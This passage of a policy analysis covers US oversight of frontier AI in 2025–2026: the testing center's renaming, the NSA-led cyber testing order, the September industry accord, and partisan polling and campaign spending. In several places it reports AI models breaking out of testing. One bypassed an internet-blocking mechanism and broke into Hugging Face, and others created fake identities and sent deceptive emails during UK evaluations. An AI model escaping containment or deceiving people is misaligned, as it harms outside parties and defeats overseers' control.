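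The US AI Safety Institute survived the change of government. Its first director left in February 2025, and in June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. But he kept it as the industry's main government contact for voluntary testing and told it to concentrate on demonstrable dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. That September, CAISI published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The Republican administration was therefore still testing models and publishing at least some of the results months before any new threat had changed its policy.

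### How testing returned to the White House

In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its model Claude Mythos could find thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software. Attackers could exploit such flaws faster than defenders could fix them. Anthropic therefore withheld the model from the public and gave a preview to about 150 organisations involved in cyber defence, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*.

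Within weeks, CAISI signed testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were still in effect, though officials had renegotiated them to fit Trump's policies, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The government now had access to models from five developers, up from two under Biden.

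The White House was also drafting an executive order. An early version asked companies to let the government examine their most capable models for 90 days before release. Trump called off the signing in May, a few hours before it was due to take place, and told reporters he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been his chief AI adviser, had reportedly warned him that voluntary review could lead to a licensing requirement.

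That could happen without any change in the law. PPC Land reports a similar warning from the consultant Craig McDonogh, who argues that voluntary practices tend to become expected and then mandatory, especially if a model that skipped the review later causes harm. Business customers might also refuse to buy a model that officials had not examined. Companies would then need government approval in practice, even though officials never had to justify a licensing system to Congress or defend one in court. The length of the review also matters, because developers often release new models a few months apart.

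Trump signed a shorter version on 2 June 2026. Sacks called the cut to 30 days a "game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases.

### What the June order set up

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave a central role in the process to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks. Officials had 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities and choose a threshold. After consulting other officials, the NSA's director decides whether a model has crossed that threshold, which makes it a "covered frontier model".

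A developer can ask whether a model it is developing qualifies, and can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days. The developer and officials also pick "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early to strengthen their defences. The 30 days come before the release to these partners, although many press accounts say they come before public release. If partners have a model for several weeks before everyone else, the government will have seen it earlier than those accounts imply.

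The order explicitly rules out using this section to create mandatory licensing or clearance. But Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, observed that although a developer can refuse to hand over a model, it can't refuse the label, which rests on a secret test it can't contest (quoted by Breaking Defense). The administration has separately required Anthropic to suspend access to one of its models, according to the Congressional Research Service, and this may also put some pressure on companies to cooperate.

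Trump's order only partly fits PPC Land's description of it as a voluntary version of almost exactly what he had abolished. Officials under Biden's order received reports on a wide range of dangers, including biological weapons and models that could evade human control, whereas officials under Trump's can receive the model itself, but mainly to judge how well it can hack. For that danger, direct access could tell them much more than a company's own account of its tests. The two agreements that the AI Safety Institute signed in 2024 are a closer precedent for Trump's order.

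The order also moved cyber testing, which had been part of CAISI's job, to the NSA. In *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI*, deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues (2026) warn that this parallel process could leave companies unsure which agency to deal with. They credit the order with making the government's expectations clear to developers, since Anthropic had to work these out for itself with Mythos. But keeping the criteria secret undoes some of that benefit, and hospitals or utilities can't check an assessment they aren't allowed to see.

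### A finished framework that stayed secret

Officials completed the framework by the 1 August deadline, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, and briefed the companies three days later. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish it.

Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people familiar with the briefing, whom Nolan (2026) cites in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. The framework reportedly covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities that pose a "national security risk", without clearly defining either term. Companies are supposed to submit models that are almost ready to launch. A mixed group of officials, rather than one agency, reviews them in a high-security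 setting, and a company's own employees may have only limited access to the model during the review.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, appear to be outside the framework. That would exclude the Chinese models that most worry US officials, though Chinese companies would be unlikely to submit them anyway. American open-weight developers worry that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

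Officials have a good reason to keep the test questions secret, since a developer could train a model to do well on them and an attacker could learn which weaknesses the government looks for. That doesn't justify hiding the basic rules about which models qualify, who reviews them and what happens if a model fails. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants stronger federal rules, objected that a rulebook does not work if only the companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's approach. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, is co-sponsoring a bill with Republican support that would move the work to a civilian agency, where the public could question it.

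These complaints come from people who disagree about how much regulation AI needs. Secrecy makes a safeguard hard to attack, but it also makes it hard to defend, because potential supporters can't tell whether it works.

### The September accord

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had got into other organisations' computer systems during testing. On 29 September Trump met the industry's leaders at the White House and signed a short accord with six of them: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Musk of xAI. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, calls for "four layers of controls and audits" at each company, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super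 intelligence* (2026).

The first layer is internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and use. The second is an internal team that checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. The third is an independent outside auditor or evaluator, who makes the same assessment. The fourth is an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

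Each layer is meant to catch failures in the one before. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety concerns months before the company's models broke into other organisations' systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A board committee could help in such a case only if the internal team can reach it without going through those leaders.

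None of the four layers gives a government agency a role. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no announced means of enforcement. Republican House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that fell short, according to Gold and Talcott (2026) in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*. Trump said the accord was "morally binding" and that outsiders would find it very hard to inspect such complex models. He was considering a 10-person board to oversee safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). By early November, his administration hadn't explained how it would monitor the companies.

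The table compares the accord with the commitments of 2023.

| Subject | July 2023 commitments | September 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, with eight more in September | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI |
| The company's own tests | Red-team new models for misuse, societal risks and national security risks, including biological, chemical and cyber dangers | Monitor capabilities and alignment in training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical dangers |
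| Models acting on their own | Examine whether models can copy themselves or control physical systems | Ensure that models don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" |
| Outside checks | Use outside red-teamers and encourage others to report flaws | Have an independent auditor or evaluator assess the controls |
| Oversight within the company | No clause | An internal checking team and an independent board committee |
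| Sharing information | Share risks and dangerous capabilities with governments and other companies | Meet other companies regularly to set standards |
| Protecting model weights | Invest in cybersecurity and guard against insiders | No separate clause |
| Public reports | Publish each major model's capabilities, limits and suitable uses | No clause |
| AI-generated content | Develop watermarks or other ways to identify generated sound and images | No clause |
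| Bias and privacy | Give priority to research on these risks | No clause |
| Social benefits | Build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change | A general aim of building a positive future |
| Future law | Keep the promises until regulation covers the same issues | Accept that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time |
| Enforcement | None | None announced |

A company's management takes on more under the accord than it did under the 2023 commitments. An auditor who examines the whole system of controls could find problems that a red team hired to attack one model would miss, and a board committee makes particular people responsible for acting on the findings. But the companies no longer promise to tell the public or the government what they find, so an auditor could report a serious weakness to the board without informing anyone outside the company.

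The clauses on bias and discrimination are gone, which is what we would expect from political coding, since the parties disagree about them far more than about biological weapons. Meta and YouTube similarly kept their least partisan moderation rules. But the accord also lacks clauses on labelling AI-generated content and on protecting model weights from theft, and the latter is not a partisan issue. A simpler explanation is that the accord was a response to a series of hacking incidents and covers little else. It also omits the 2023 promise to work on society's greatest challenges, though that promise was not really a safeguard.

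Companies had already adopted several of the accord's practices, according to Deutscher (2026) in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, but the practices had not always worked. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had first bypassed a mechanism meant to keep it off the internet. The accord may therefore change companies' behaviour little at first, unless the outside auditors are more demanding than the companies' own staff.

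Supporters of the Joint Commitment on Frontier AI see it as a reasonable start because companies know their models better than officials do and can revise a voluntary standard as soon as a new danger appears. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers it a positive step in many ways but says it leaves questions open. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center replies that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies will reduce the risks. Amodei signed the commitment but called it only "a start", while Sacks welcomed it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

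### A third name and a smaller role

Trump signed another order on the day of the accord, telling agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The center was in poor condition in early November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation.

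The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. In April the government hired a new director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. Even OpenAI, whose models it tests, has urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

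Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. They spoke anonymously to protect people still working there, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics worry that political appointees could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. An informal arrangement may leave little record of who asked for findings to be changed, whereas a formal transfer would leave documents that Congress could request.

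Being closer to the president could also help the centre. Some people argue that it would gain prominence and perhaps money, and it has little of either now. As an office deep inside the Commerce Department, it has little leverage over companies worth more than a trillion dollars, and it might get access to a model sooner if the White House called the developer. Congress would still have to approve a larger budget, but lawmakers from the president's party would be more likely to agree if he asked for it. However, the centre would probably become more strongly associated with Trump, which could make it a target for the next Democratic administration.

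Testing powerful models also takes money because the tests themselves can be dangerous. Nolan reports that in July 2026, during cyber evaluations by Britain's AI Security Institute, models from Anthropic and OpenAI took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. They created fake identities and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off some of their safeguards, and it has since been building new network controls and real-time monitoring. The US centre, which has $10 million and no permanent director, should be at least as worried about losing control of its tests as the far better funded British institute.

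### What survived on paper and in function

| Safeguard | On paper, late 2026 | In function, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 voluntary commitments | Still standing, since no regulation has replaced them | Companies still test their models, but the government does not check whether they keep the promises |
| Duty to report large models and test results | Revoked in January 2025 | Ended |
| Civilian testing centre | Exists under its third name | Weakened by turnover and doubts about its independence |
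| Government access before release | Agreements with five companies, plus the June order | Wider than under Biden, but voluntary |
| Published findings | Never a legal requirement | Halted by August 2026 |

The 2023 commitments formally remain in place, partly because a new president had nothing to repeal. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*, published in June 2026, cites White House voluntary commitments as a foundation for federal rules. But no official has to test whether a company still keeps the commitments, so they are also the easiest to neglect.

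Government access to AI models has done better than the other safeguards, and more developers have signed agreements than under Biden. It is much harder to judge how well officials use that access, because the August framework is secret and the centre's reports have stopped. The public can see that testing exists but can't tell how many models officials have examined, how thoroughly, or whether a company has changed anything as a result. Publishing the findings would let outsiders compare them with a company's claims, and would make it awkward for the government or the company to ignore a bad result.

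### Did the practice survive, or did a new threat revive it?

The threat explains the timing well. For 15 months the administration had shown little interest in extending pre-release testing, and then it signed three agreements and an executive order within about two months of Mythos. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) argues that AI had crossed a threshold that no administration could ignore. Klare also points to Mythos, along with evidence of models evading their safeguards and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military uses. The order's narrow focus on hacking fits this account, and so does Europe's response. American party politics presumably mattered little to the European Commission, which negotiated its own access to Mythos and announced an agreement the day before Trump signed the order, according to PPC Land.

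The government could respond quickly when Mythos appeared partly because CAISI already had staff, working relationships with Anthropic and OpenAI, and agreements it could adapt for other companies. Semafor reported that officials expected the August framework to mirror evaluations already under way. If Trump had abolished the institute along with Biden's order, officials would probably still have wanted to test Mythos, but they would have had to find testers and negotiate terms during an emergency.

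Public pressure may also have mattered, especially for the accord, which Trump signed five weeks before the midterm elections, when polls showed widespread worry about AI. It doesn't easily explain the June order, which Trump signed without a public ceremony and which set up a classified testing process.

Most likely, government testing survived the change of party in a small, inconspicuous form, and a new threat then made it a priority. It helped that Republicans could treat the threat as a matter of national security, where they had no reason to defer to Biden's approach. Dangers that have not yet caused a comparable scare have received less attention. The NSA now has a mandate to test models for hacking, while the civilian centre that also handles biological and chemical risks still has no permanent director.

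## Is AI safety becoming a partisan issue?

Government testing of AI models survived the last change of president, when few voters were paying attention. More are paying attention now. In December 2025, 7% of Americans put AI among the five issues they most wanted the president and Congress to work on. By October 2026, 21% did, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), though inflation was far ahead at 61%.

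Republican and Democratic voters mostly agree that the government should do more about AI. They disagree sharply about Trump's handling of AI, and increasingly about AI companies. Both parties are split in Congress, although the president has taken a clear position.

### What voters want

Navigator, a polling project allied with Democrats, found that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less. Navigator's alliance with Democrats probably doesn't explain this result, since Rasmussen, whose polls usually lean towards Republicans, found that 64% of likely voters thought the government needed to regulate AI, up from 61% in March.

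Three polls from September 2026 asked about more specific choices. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll that sorted people by their 2024 vote instead of party. The third, *Trump and AI*, is an online survey of likely voters.

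| View | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants more regulation of AI | Navigator, early October | 74% | 61% | 13 points |
| Puts safety ahead of innovation | *Trump and AI*, 1,007 likely voters, 15–16 September | 80% | 73% | 7 points |
| Thinks AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, 2,140 adults, 24–28 September | 76% | 54% | 22 points |
| Sees at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | Politico, over 2,000 adults, September | 70% (Harris voters) | 60% (Trump voters) | 10 points |
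| Wants to pause AI development | Politico, same poll | 58% (Harris voters) | 44% (Trump voters) | 14 points |

Democrats are more worried on every question, but a majority of Republicans share their view on all but the pause. As a rough comparison, the parties were 7 points apart on school vaccine requirements in 2019 and 28 points apart in 2023, so the 13-point gap on AI regulation is noticeable but not yet large.

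Competition with China divides people more than safety does. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 73% of Americans thought developing AI safely and responsibly was more important than keeping the country's lead, while 23% put the lead first. International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026) reports that 55% in the same poll thought slowing AI down would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. But *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that respondents to a Politico poll were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and possibly fall behind, and that Trump voters gave more weight to staying ahead.

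The wording may account for much of that difference. Respondents give up nothing by saying they prefer safety, whereas Politico's question described what the country might lose. Delay alone doesn't seem to deter people. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% of adults supported making companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Opponents of regulation therefore have a good reason to talk about China.

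None of these pollsters varied which party backed a proposal, so their results measure polarization rather than political coding. A voter who supports more regulation in these polls might answer differently if told that the other party wrote the bill.

### Does ideology predict these views?

A seven-country survey suggests that the left and right don't disagree much about regulating AI. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people, including 2,012 in the United States, and asked them to choose between pairs of invented regulatory proposals. Each proposal favoured safety or innovation, gave authority to governments or companies, and applied nationally or internationally.

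People chose safety proposals more often than innovation proposals, by 12 percentage points, about four times the gap on either of the other two features. Americans also preferred government authority to company self-regulation. Left–right ideology predicted neither support for regulation in general nor which kind people chose. People who saw AI as risky, unpredictable and likely to affect them personally favored safety more strongly.

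Lundgren and Tallberg's study is good evidence that disagreement over AI regulation doesn't follow automatically from being left-wing or right-wing, but it is weaker evidence about American parties. They pooled seven countries to test the effect of ideology, and only about a seventh of the sample was American. Ideology is also not the same as party, and "left" means something different in China than in the United States.

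The analysis of general support also has a statistical problem, because it compared people with similar perceptions of risk. If Trump persuades Republicans that AI is less dangerous than they thought, and they want less regulation as a result, this kind of analysis would show an effect of risk perception and little effect of politics. The comparison of left and right in the choice experiment doesn't have this problem, and it found no difference either. But the researchers finished their survey nine months before Trump began publicly attacking AI safety warnings.

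### Whom voters trust

Opinions of leaders follow party much more closely than opinions of policy do. In the *Trump and AI* poll, 4% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans approved of how Trump was handling AI. That is a gap of 36 points, while the same people were only 7 points apart on safety. Even so, 42% of Republicans weren't sure what they thought of his record, an unusually high figure for a president's own party.

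Democrats now trust government regulation less than Republicans do, a reversal since 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*. Pew asked the same two questions in 2024 and in February 2026.

| Has little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
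| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

The change of party in the White House is the obvious explanation for the first row. People trust the government more when their own party runs it, so a Democratic president would probably reverse the pattern. Distrust of the regulator also doesn't imply opposition to regulation, since many Democrats evidently want strict rules but doubt that the current administration will enforce them.

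The second row may matter more, because the companies didn't change hands. Republicans and Democrats distrusted them equally in 2024, but by 2026 the parties were 12 points apart. The Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual survey of companies' reputations, found a similar change. OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026). The gaps for Meta, Nvidia and X also grew in the same direction.

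In the survey, 35% of Democrats and 44% of Republicans said their opinion of AI had improved over the past year. The Washington Times therefore overstated the result when it concluded that Democrats had "almost no favorable view" of AI companies. Anthropic, which appeared in the survey's ranking of 100 companies for the first time, placed 15th and had a partisan gap of only 1 point. OpenAI placed 68th.

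Neither party has a secure lead with voters on AI. On 15 September, a New York Times/Siena poll put Republicans ahead on the issue by 42% to 40% (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported that Democrats had a "significant advantage" among 1,074 likely voters.

These results conflict less than they seem to. The 2-point lead in the Times poll was within its margin of error, so the poll effectively found a tie. The polls also differed in timing. Trump dismissed the danger from AI as a "HOAX" in a post on 14 September. The Times had finished its interviews by the 15th, so few if any of its respondents can have known about the post, whereas Rasmussen began interviewing on the 16th. Rasmussen's polls usually lean Republican, so its methods are unlikely to have created a Democratic lead.

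The results also depend on which answers a pollster offers. On 29 September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) had Democrats ahead by 42% to 29% among registered voters. The Democratic share was almost the same as in the Times poll, but the Republican share was 13 points lower, and more people named neither party. AP-NORC interviewed adults in the same week and let them say they trusted neither party or both equally. Only 23% chose the Democrats and 21% the Republicans, while 39% trusted neither. Trump's post may have reduced his party's support somewhat, but many people apparently name a party on AI only when a pollster pushes them to.

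*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI. A party that owned the issue would normally do much better among its own supporters.

### How Anthropic became a target

Anthropic's first major clash with the second Trump administration was over its contract to supply Claude models to the Defense Department. Early in 2026, the department demanded the right to use the models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products immediately, as The Washington Times recounts.

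The Pentagon argued that elected officials and the law, not a private supplier, should decide how the military uses its tools. Anthropic replied that current models were too unreliable to choose targets without human control, and that the law had not caught up with what AI could do with personal data. The department also labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California blocked much of this while the case continued.

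Relations between Anthropic and the government improved in April, when the Mythos model alarmed officials and the government needed the company's cooperation, but they remained uneasy. Some Anthropic staff asked about a meeting between Trump and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and White House officials advised against it. One said "Dario's a little too weird" for the president, according to Curi and Caputo (2026) in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*.

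Amodei became a much bigger target in September. An Anthropic researcher resigned and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". Amodei then published an essay urging the leading American companies to slow down together, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea. Within two weeks Trump's allies were presenting Amodei as the face of AI "doomerism", and a memo that named him, written by an outside political adviser to Trump, was circulating in the White House.

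The memo was mainly about effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Some of its members have worked on AI risk for many years. According to the memo, the movement "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "shrimp over families", a reference to some members' interest in animal welfare. The memo also brought up abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds. It did not directly attribute any of these views to Amodei, but it named him and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among the people who built the network. Her husband once led a philanthropy that funded AI safety work.

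The memo shows how someone might try to attach a party label to a technical practice. It associates worry about AI with positions that conservatives already dislike, and the parts that Curi and Caputo describe don't cover whether testing a model works or what it costs. Kahan and colleagues found that a similar association could change which cultural group worried more about the Zika virus. But this memo was aimed at Trump and a small circle around him, so it can't have affected voters much unless politicians repeated its message.

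Amodei's politics seem to have made him a more attractive target than his position on safety alone would have. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had also called for slower development, but sources told Curi and Caputo that Trump's allies saw Amodei as an easy foil because of both his politics and his focus on safety. The people around Trump also thought Anthropic employed too many Democrats and former Biden officials. However, Amodei was the best-known advocate of AI safety and had already fallen out with the administration, which could explain much of the attention even if party played no part.

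Anthropic denies being associated with effective altruism. Daniela Amodei said in 2025 that she didn't identify with the term, and Amanda Askell, a philosopher who helps write the principles Anthropic uses to train Claude, called it "not a theme of the organization". Dario Amodei has also said he isn't a member of the movement, and he often talks about AI's benefits. Some criticism of the movement comes from Democrats too. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that the movement's beliefs were crazy and dangerous.

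### The charge of self-interest

Investors allied with Trump raise a more serious objection, that the leading companies are warning of disaster to get regulation that protects them from competitors. Basu (2026) reports in *Washington's AI paralysis* that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told OpenAI and Anthropic to slow themselves down if they were so worried, and not to use Washington to force their rivals to do the same.

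Regulation could well help large companies, which can afford lawyers and testing teams more easily than small ones. Rules that cover only the most powerful models would spare most small firms, though not a newcomer trying to catch up with the leaders. Sacks's advice is harder to accept, because a company that slows down alone may let a less careful competitor take the lead. That is why Amodei asked the companies to act together.

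Trump's version of the complaint doesn't fit well with Sacks's. In his post of 14 September, Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". If the rules would ruin the companies, the companies are unlikely to be asking for them to make money.

A company's motives don't determine whether its models are dangerous, and most of the public seems to separate the two questions. In the Politico poll, only 26% thought AI leaders were warning about extinction as a marketing stunt. But people don't trust the companies to regulate themselves. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in AI companies' leaders. When Navigator asked people to pick up to three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, 48% chose independent experts and 21% chose AI companies.

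Amodei kept his access to the White House despite the attacks on him. On 29 September, five days after Curi and Caputo published their story, he joined the other chief executives in signing Trump's safety accord. The reputation survey with the 1-point gap came out in May, so it can't show whether the September campaign turned Republican voters against Anthropic.

### Divisions inside both parties

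Republican officials range from Trump, who opposes nearly all new restrictions, to senators who want the government to monitor AI models. Josh Hawley of Missouri and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, have a bill that would create a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. In September they pressed congressional leaders for a vote, writing that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough". Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, describes several other joint efforts:

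| Sponsors | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Senators John Thune (Republican) and Amy Klobuchar (Democrat) | Companies test for catastrophic risks and report them |
| Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) | The FRONTIER Act, a broad AI regulation bill |
| Representatives Nathaniel Moran (Republican) and Ted Lieu (Democrat) | AI systems must include a "kill switch" that a person can operate |

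The Thune–Klobuchar plan appears in Basu's account but not in Solender's. Thune led the Republican majority in the Senate at the time, so his involvement mattered more than an ordinary senator's. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally who was running for the Senate in Michigan, went further and said Amodei's warning had convinced him that "we must slow down development". Outside Congress, Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, proposed state AI rules in December 2025 and objected to plans in Washington to override such laws.

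Mike Johnson, the Republican House speaker, took a middle position that in practice favoured Trump. He said he would recall the House to vote "if we had the solution", but warned against stifling innovation and signalled that the House would not act before its six-week election recess. He preferred a summit with the companies, and such a meeting produced the September accord.

Democrats agreed that AI was urgent but disagreed about what to do. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who caucuses with them, and Representative Greg Casar wanted to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and to pause advanced development. Violators would face up to 20 years in prison under their plan. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan committee with power to compel testimony, and Senator Chris Van Hollen demanded that OpenAI submit its models to federal safety reviews. Barack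 Obama was privately urging the party to make AI a priority.

Members of Congress can therefore still support AI safeguards without breaking with their party. This evidence has limits, because sponsoring a bill is easy when congressional leaders are unlikely to bring it to a vote. A roll-call vote would force Republicans to choose between the bill and the president. Basu expected Trump's veto to make meaningful regulation very difficult until early 2029, whoever controlled Congress.

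### Money on both sides

The AI industry funded competing views of regulation in the 2026 midterms. Bond and McDaniel (2026), in *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, trace the spending to disagreements within the industry. Much of it came through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million by 6 November. Groups that favoured lighter regulation spent $27.9 million of this, and groups that wanted stricter rules or opposed the industry's influence spent $44.4 million.

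| Groups | Main backers | Aim | Result in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | One federal law to override state rules | Lost three competitive races, won mostly in safe seats |
| Public First | Anthropic, which gave $40 million to its non-profit arm | Binding rules for leading AI companies | Its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost |
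| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | Make the industry's political money toxic | All their targets lost |

Leading the Future and Public First each set up separate committees for Democrats and Republicans. They were trying to win allies in whichever party held power, which may have helped keep AI from becoming a simple party issue. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together took a more partisan approach. Gage reports that they went "11 for 11" against their targets, but both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so the two lists named ten people, nine of them Republicans.

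The AI industry's campaign money became a liability in some places. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that AI super PACs changed tactics before the election in response to a backlash from both parties. In South Carolina, the super PAC Leading the Future spent at least $3.2 million supporting the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won.

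### Did AI decide the midterms?

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, taking more than 40 House seats from Republicans. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But a voter can consider an issue important without it changing which party they choose. Hashim (2026) judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

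Public First's record supports Hashim, because a candidate's party was evidently a better guide to the result than their AI backers were. The network backed candidates of both parties because they favoured AI safety. The four Democrats whom Gage lists won, while four of the five Republicans lost. If voters had been choosing mainly on AI, the Republicans should have done better. In Florida's 25th district, the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, backed by Leading the Future, beat the Republican Scott Singer, backed by Public First.

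A national swing towards Democrats can't explain every result. Guardrails Alliance also opposed Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles, who lost. But there are too few cases like his to show how many votes the issue moved. Super PACs also choose races they think they can influence, so their wins and losses are a poor measure of what their money achieved.

AI had a clearer effect where people could vote on it directly. Voters decided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states. Republicans largely agreed with Democrats. In September, they opposed a data centre in their own community by 52% to 18%, according to UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026), and even Trump's strongest supporters opposed one by 42% to 25%.

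Voters who oppose data centres don't necessarily support testing AI models, and may have no view on who should examine a model before its release. They objected to the buildings' use of water and land, the disruption and the effect on electricity bills, as well as to AI itself. But the measures do show Republican voters rejecting something that Trump strongly promotes, so his position isn't enough to settle the question for them.

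The election could still make AI safety more partisan. Hashim expected the new Congress to pass a stronger law than the FRONTIER Act within months, with compulsory testing and government approval of the most powerful models. If Democrats hold 56 Senate seats, as the early count suggests they might, they would need only four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster, and then Trump's signature. Hashim thought the Republicans' defeat might make both easier to get. But larger majorities give Democrats less reason to compromise with Republicans on the law's contents, and most of the Republican candidates Public First supported will not be in Congress to vote for it.

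## Can wording keep a safety commitment out of party politics?

Companies and campaigners can choose how to describe a safeguard, even though they can't choose which politicians praise or attack it. They can present the same test of an AI model as a duty to humanity, a defence against terrorists or quality control. Researchers call switching justifications in this way "reframing". Reframing experiments keep the policy the same and change the reasons given for it, unlike party cue experiments, which change its sponsor.

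### Arguments fitted to the audience

The best-known case for reframing draws on moral foundations theory, which sorts people's moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. American liberals tend to stress care and fairness, while conservatives give more weight than liberals do to loyalty, authority and purity. Feinberg and Willer (2013), in *The moral roots of environmental attitudes*, suspected that environmentalists were making liberal arguments to everyone. Their coders rated 51 online videos and 232 newspaper opinion pieces, and care was the most prominent concern in both sets and purity the least.

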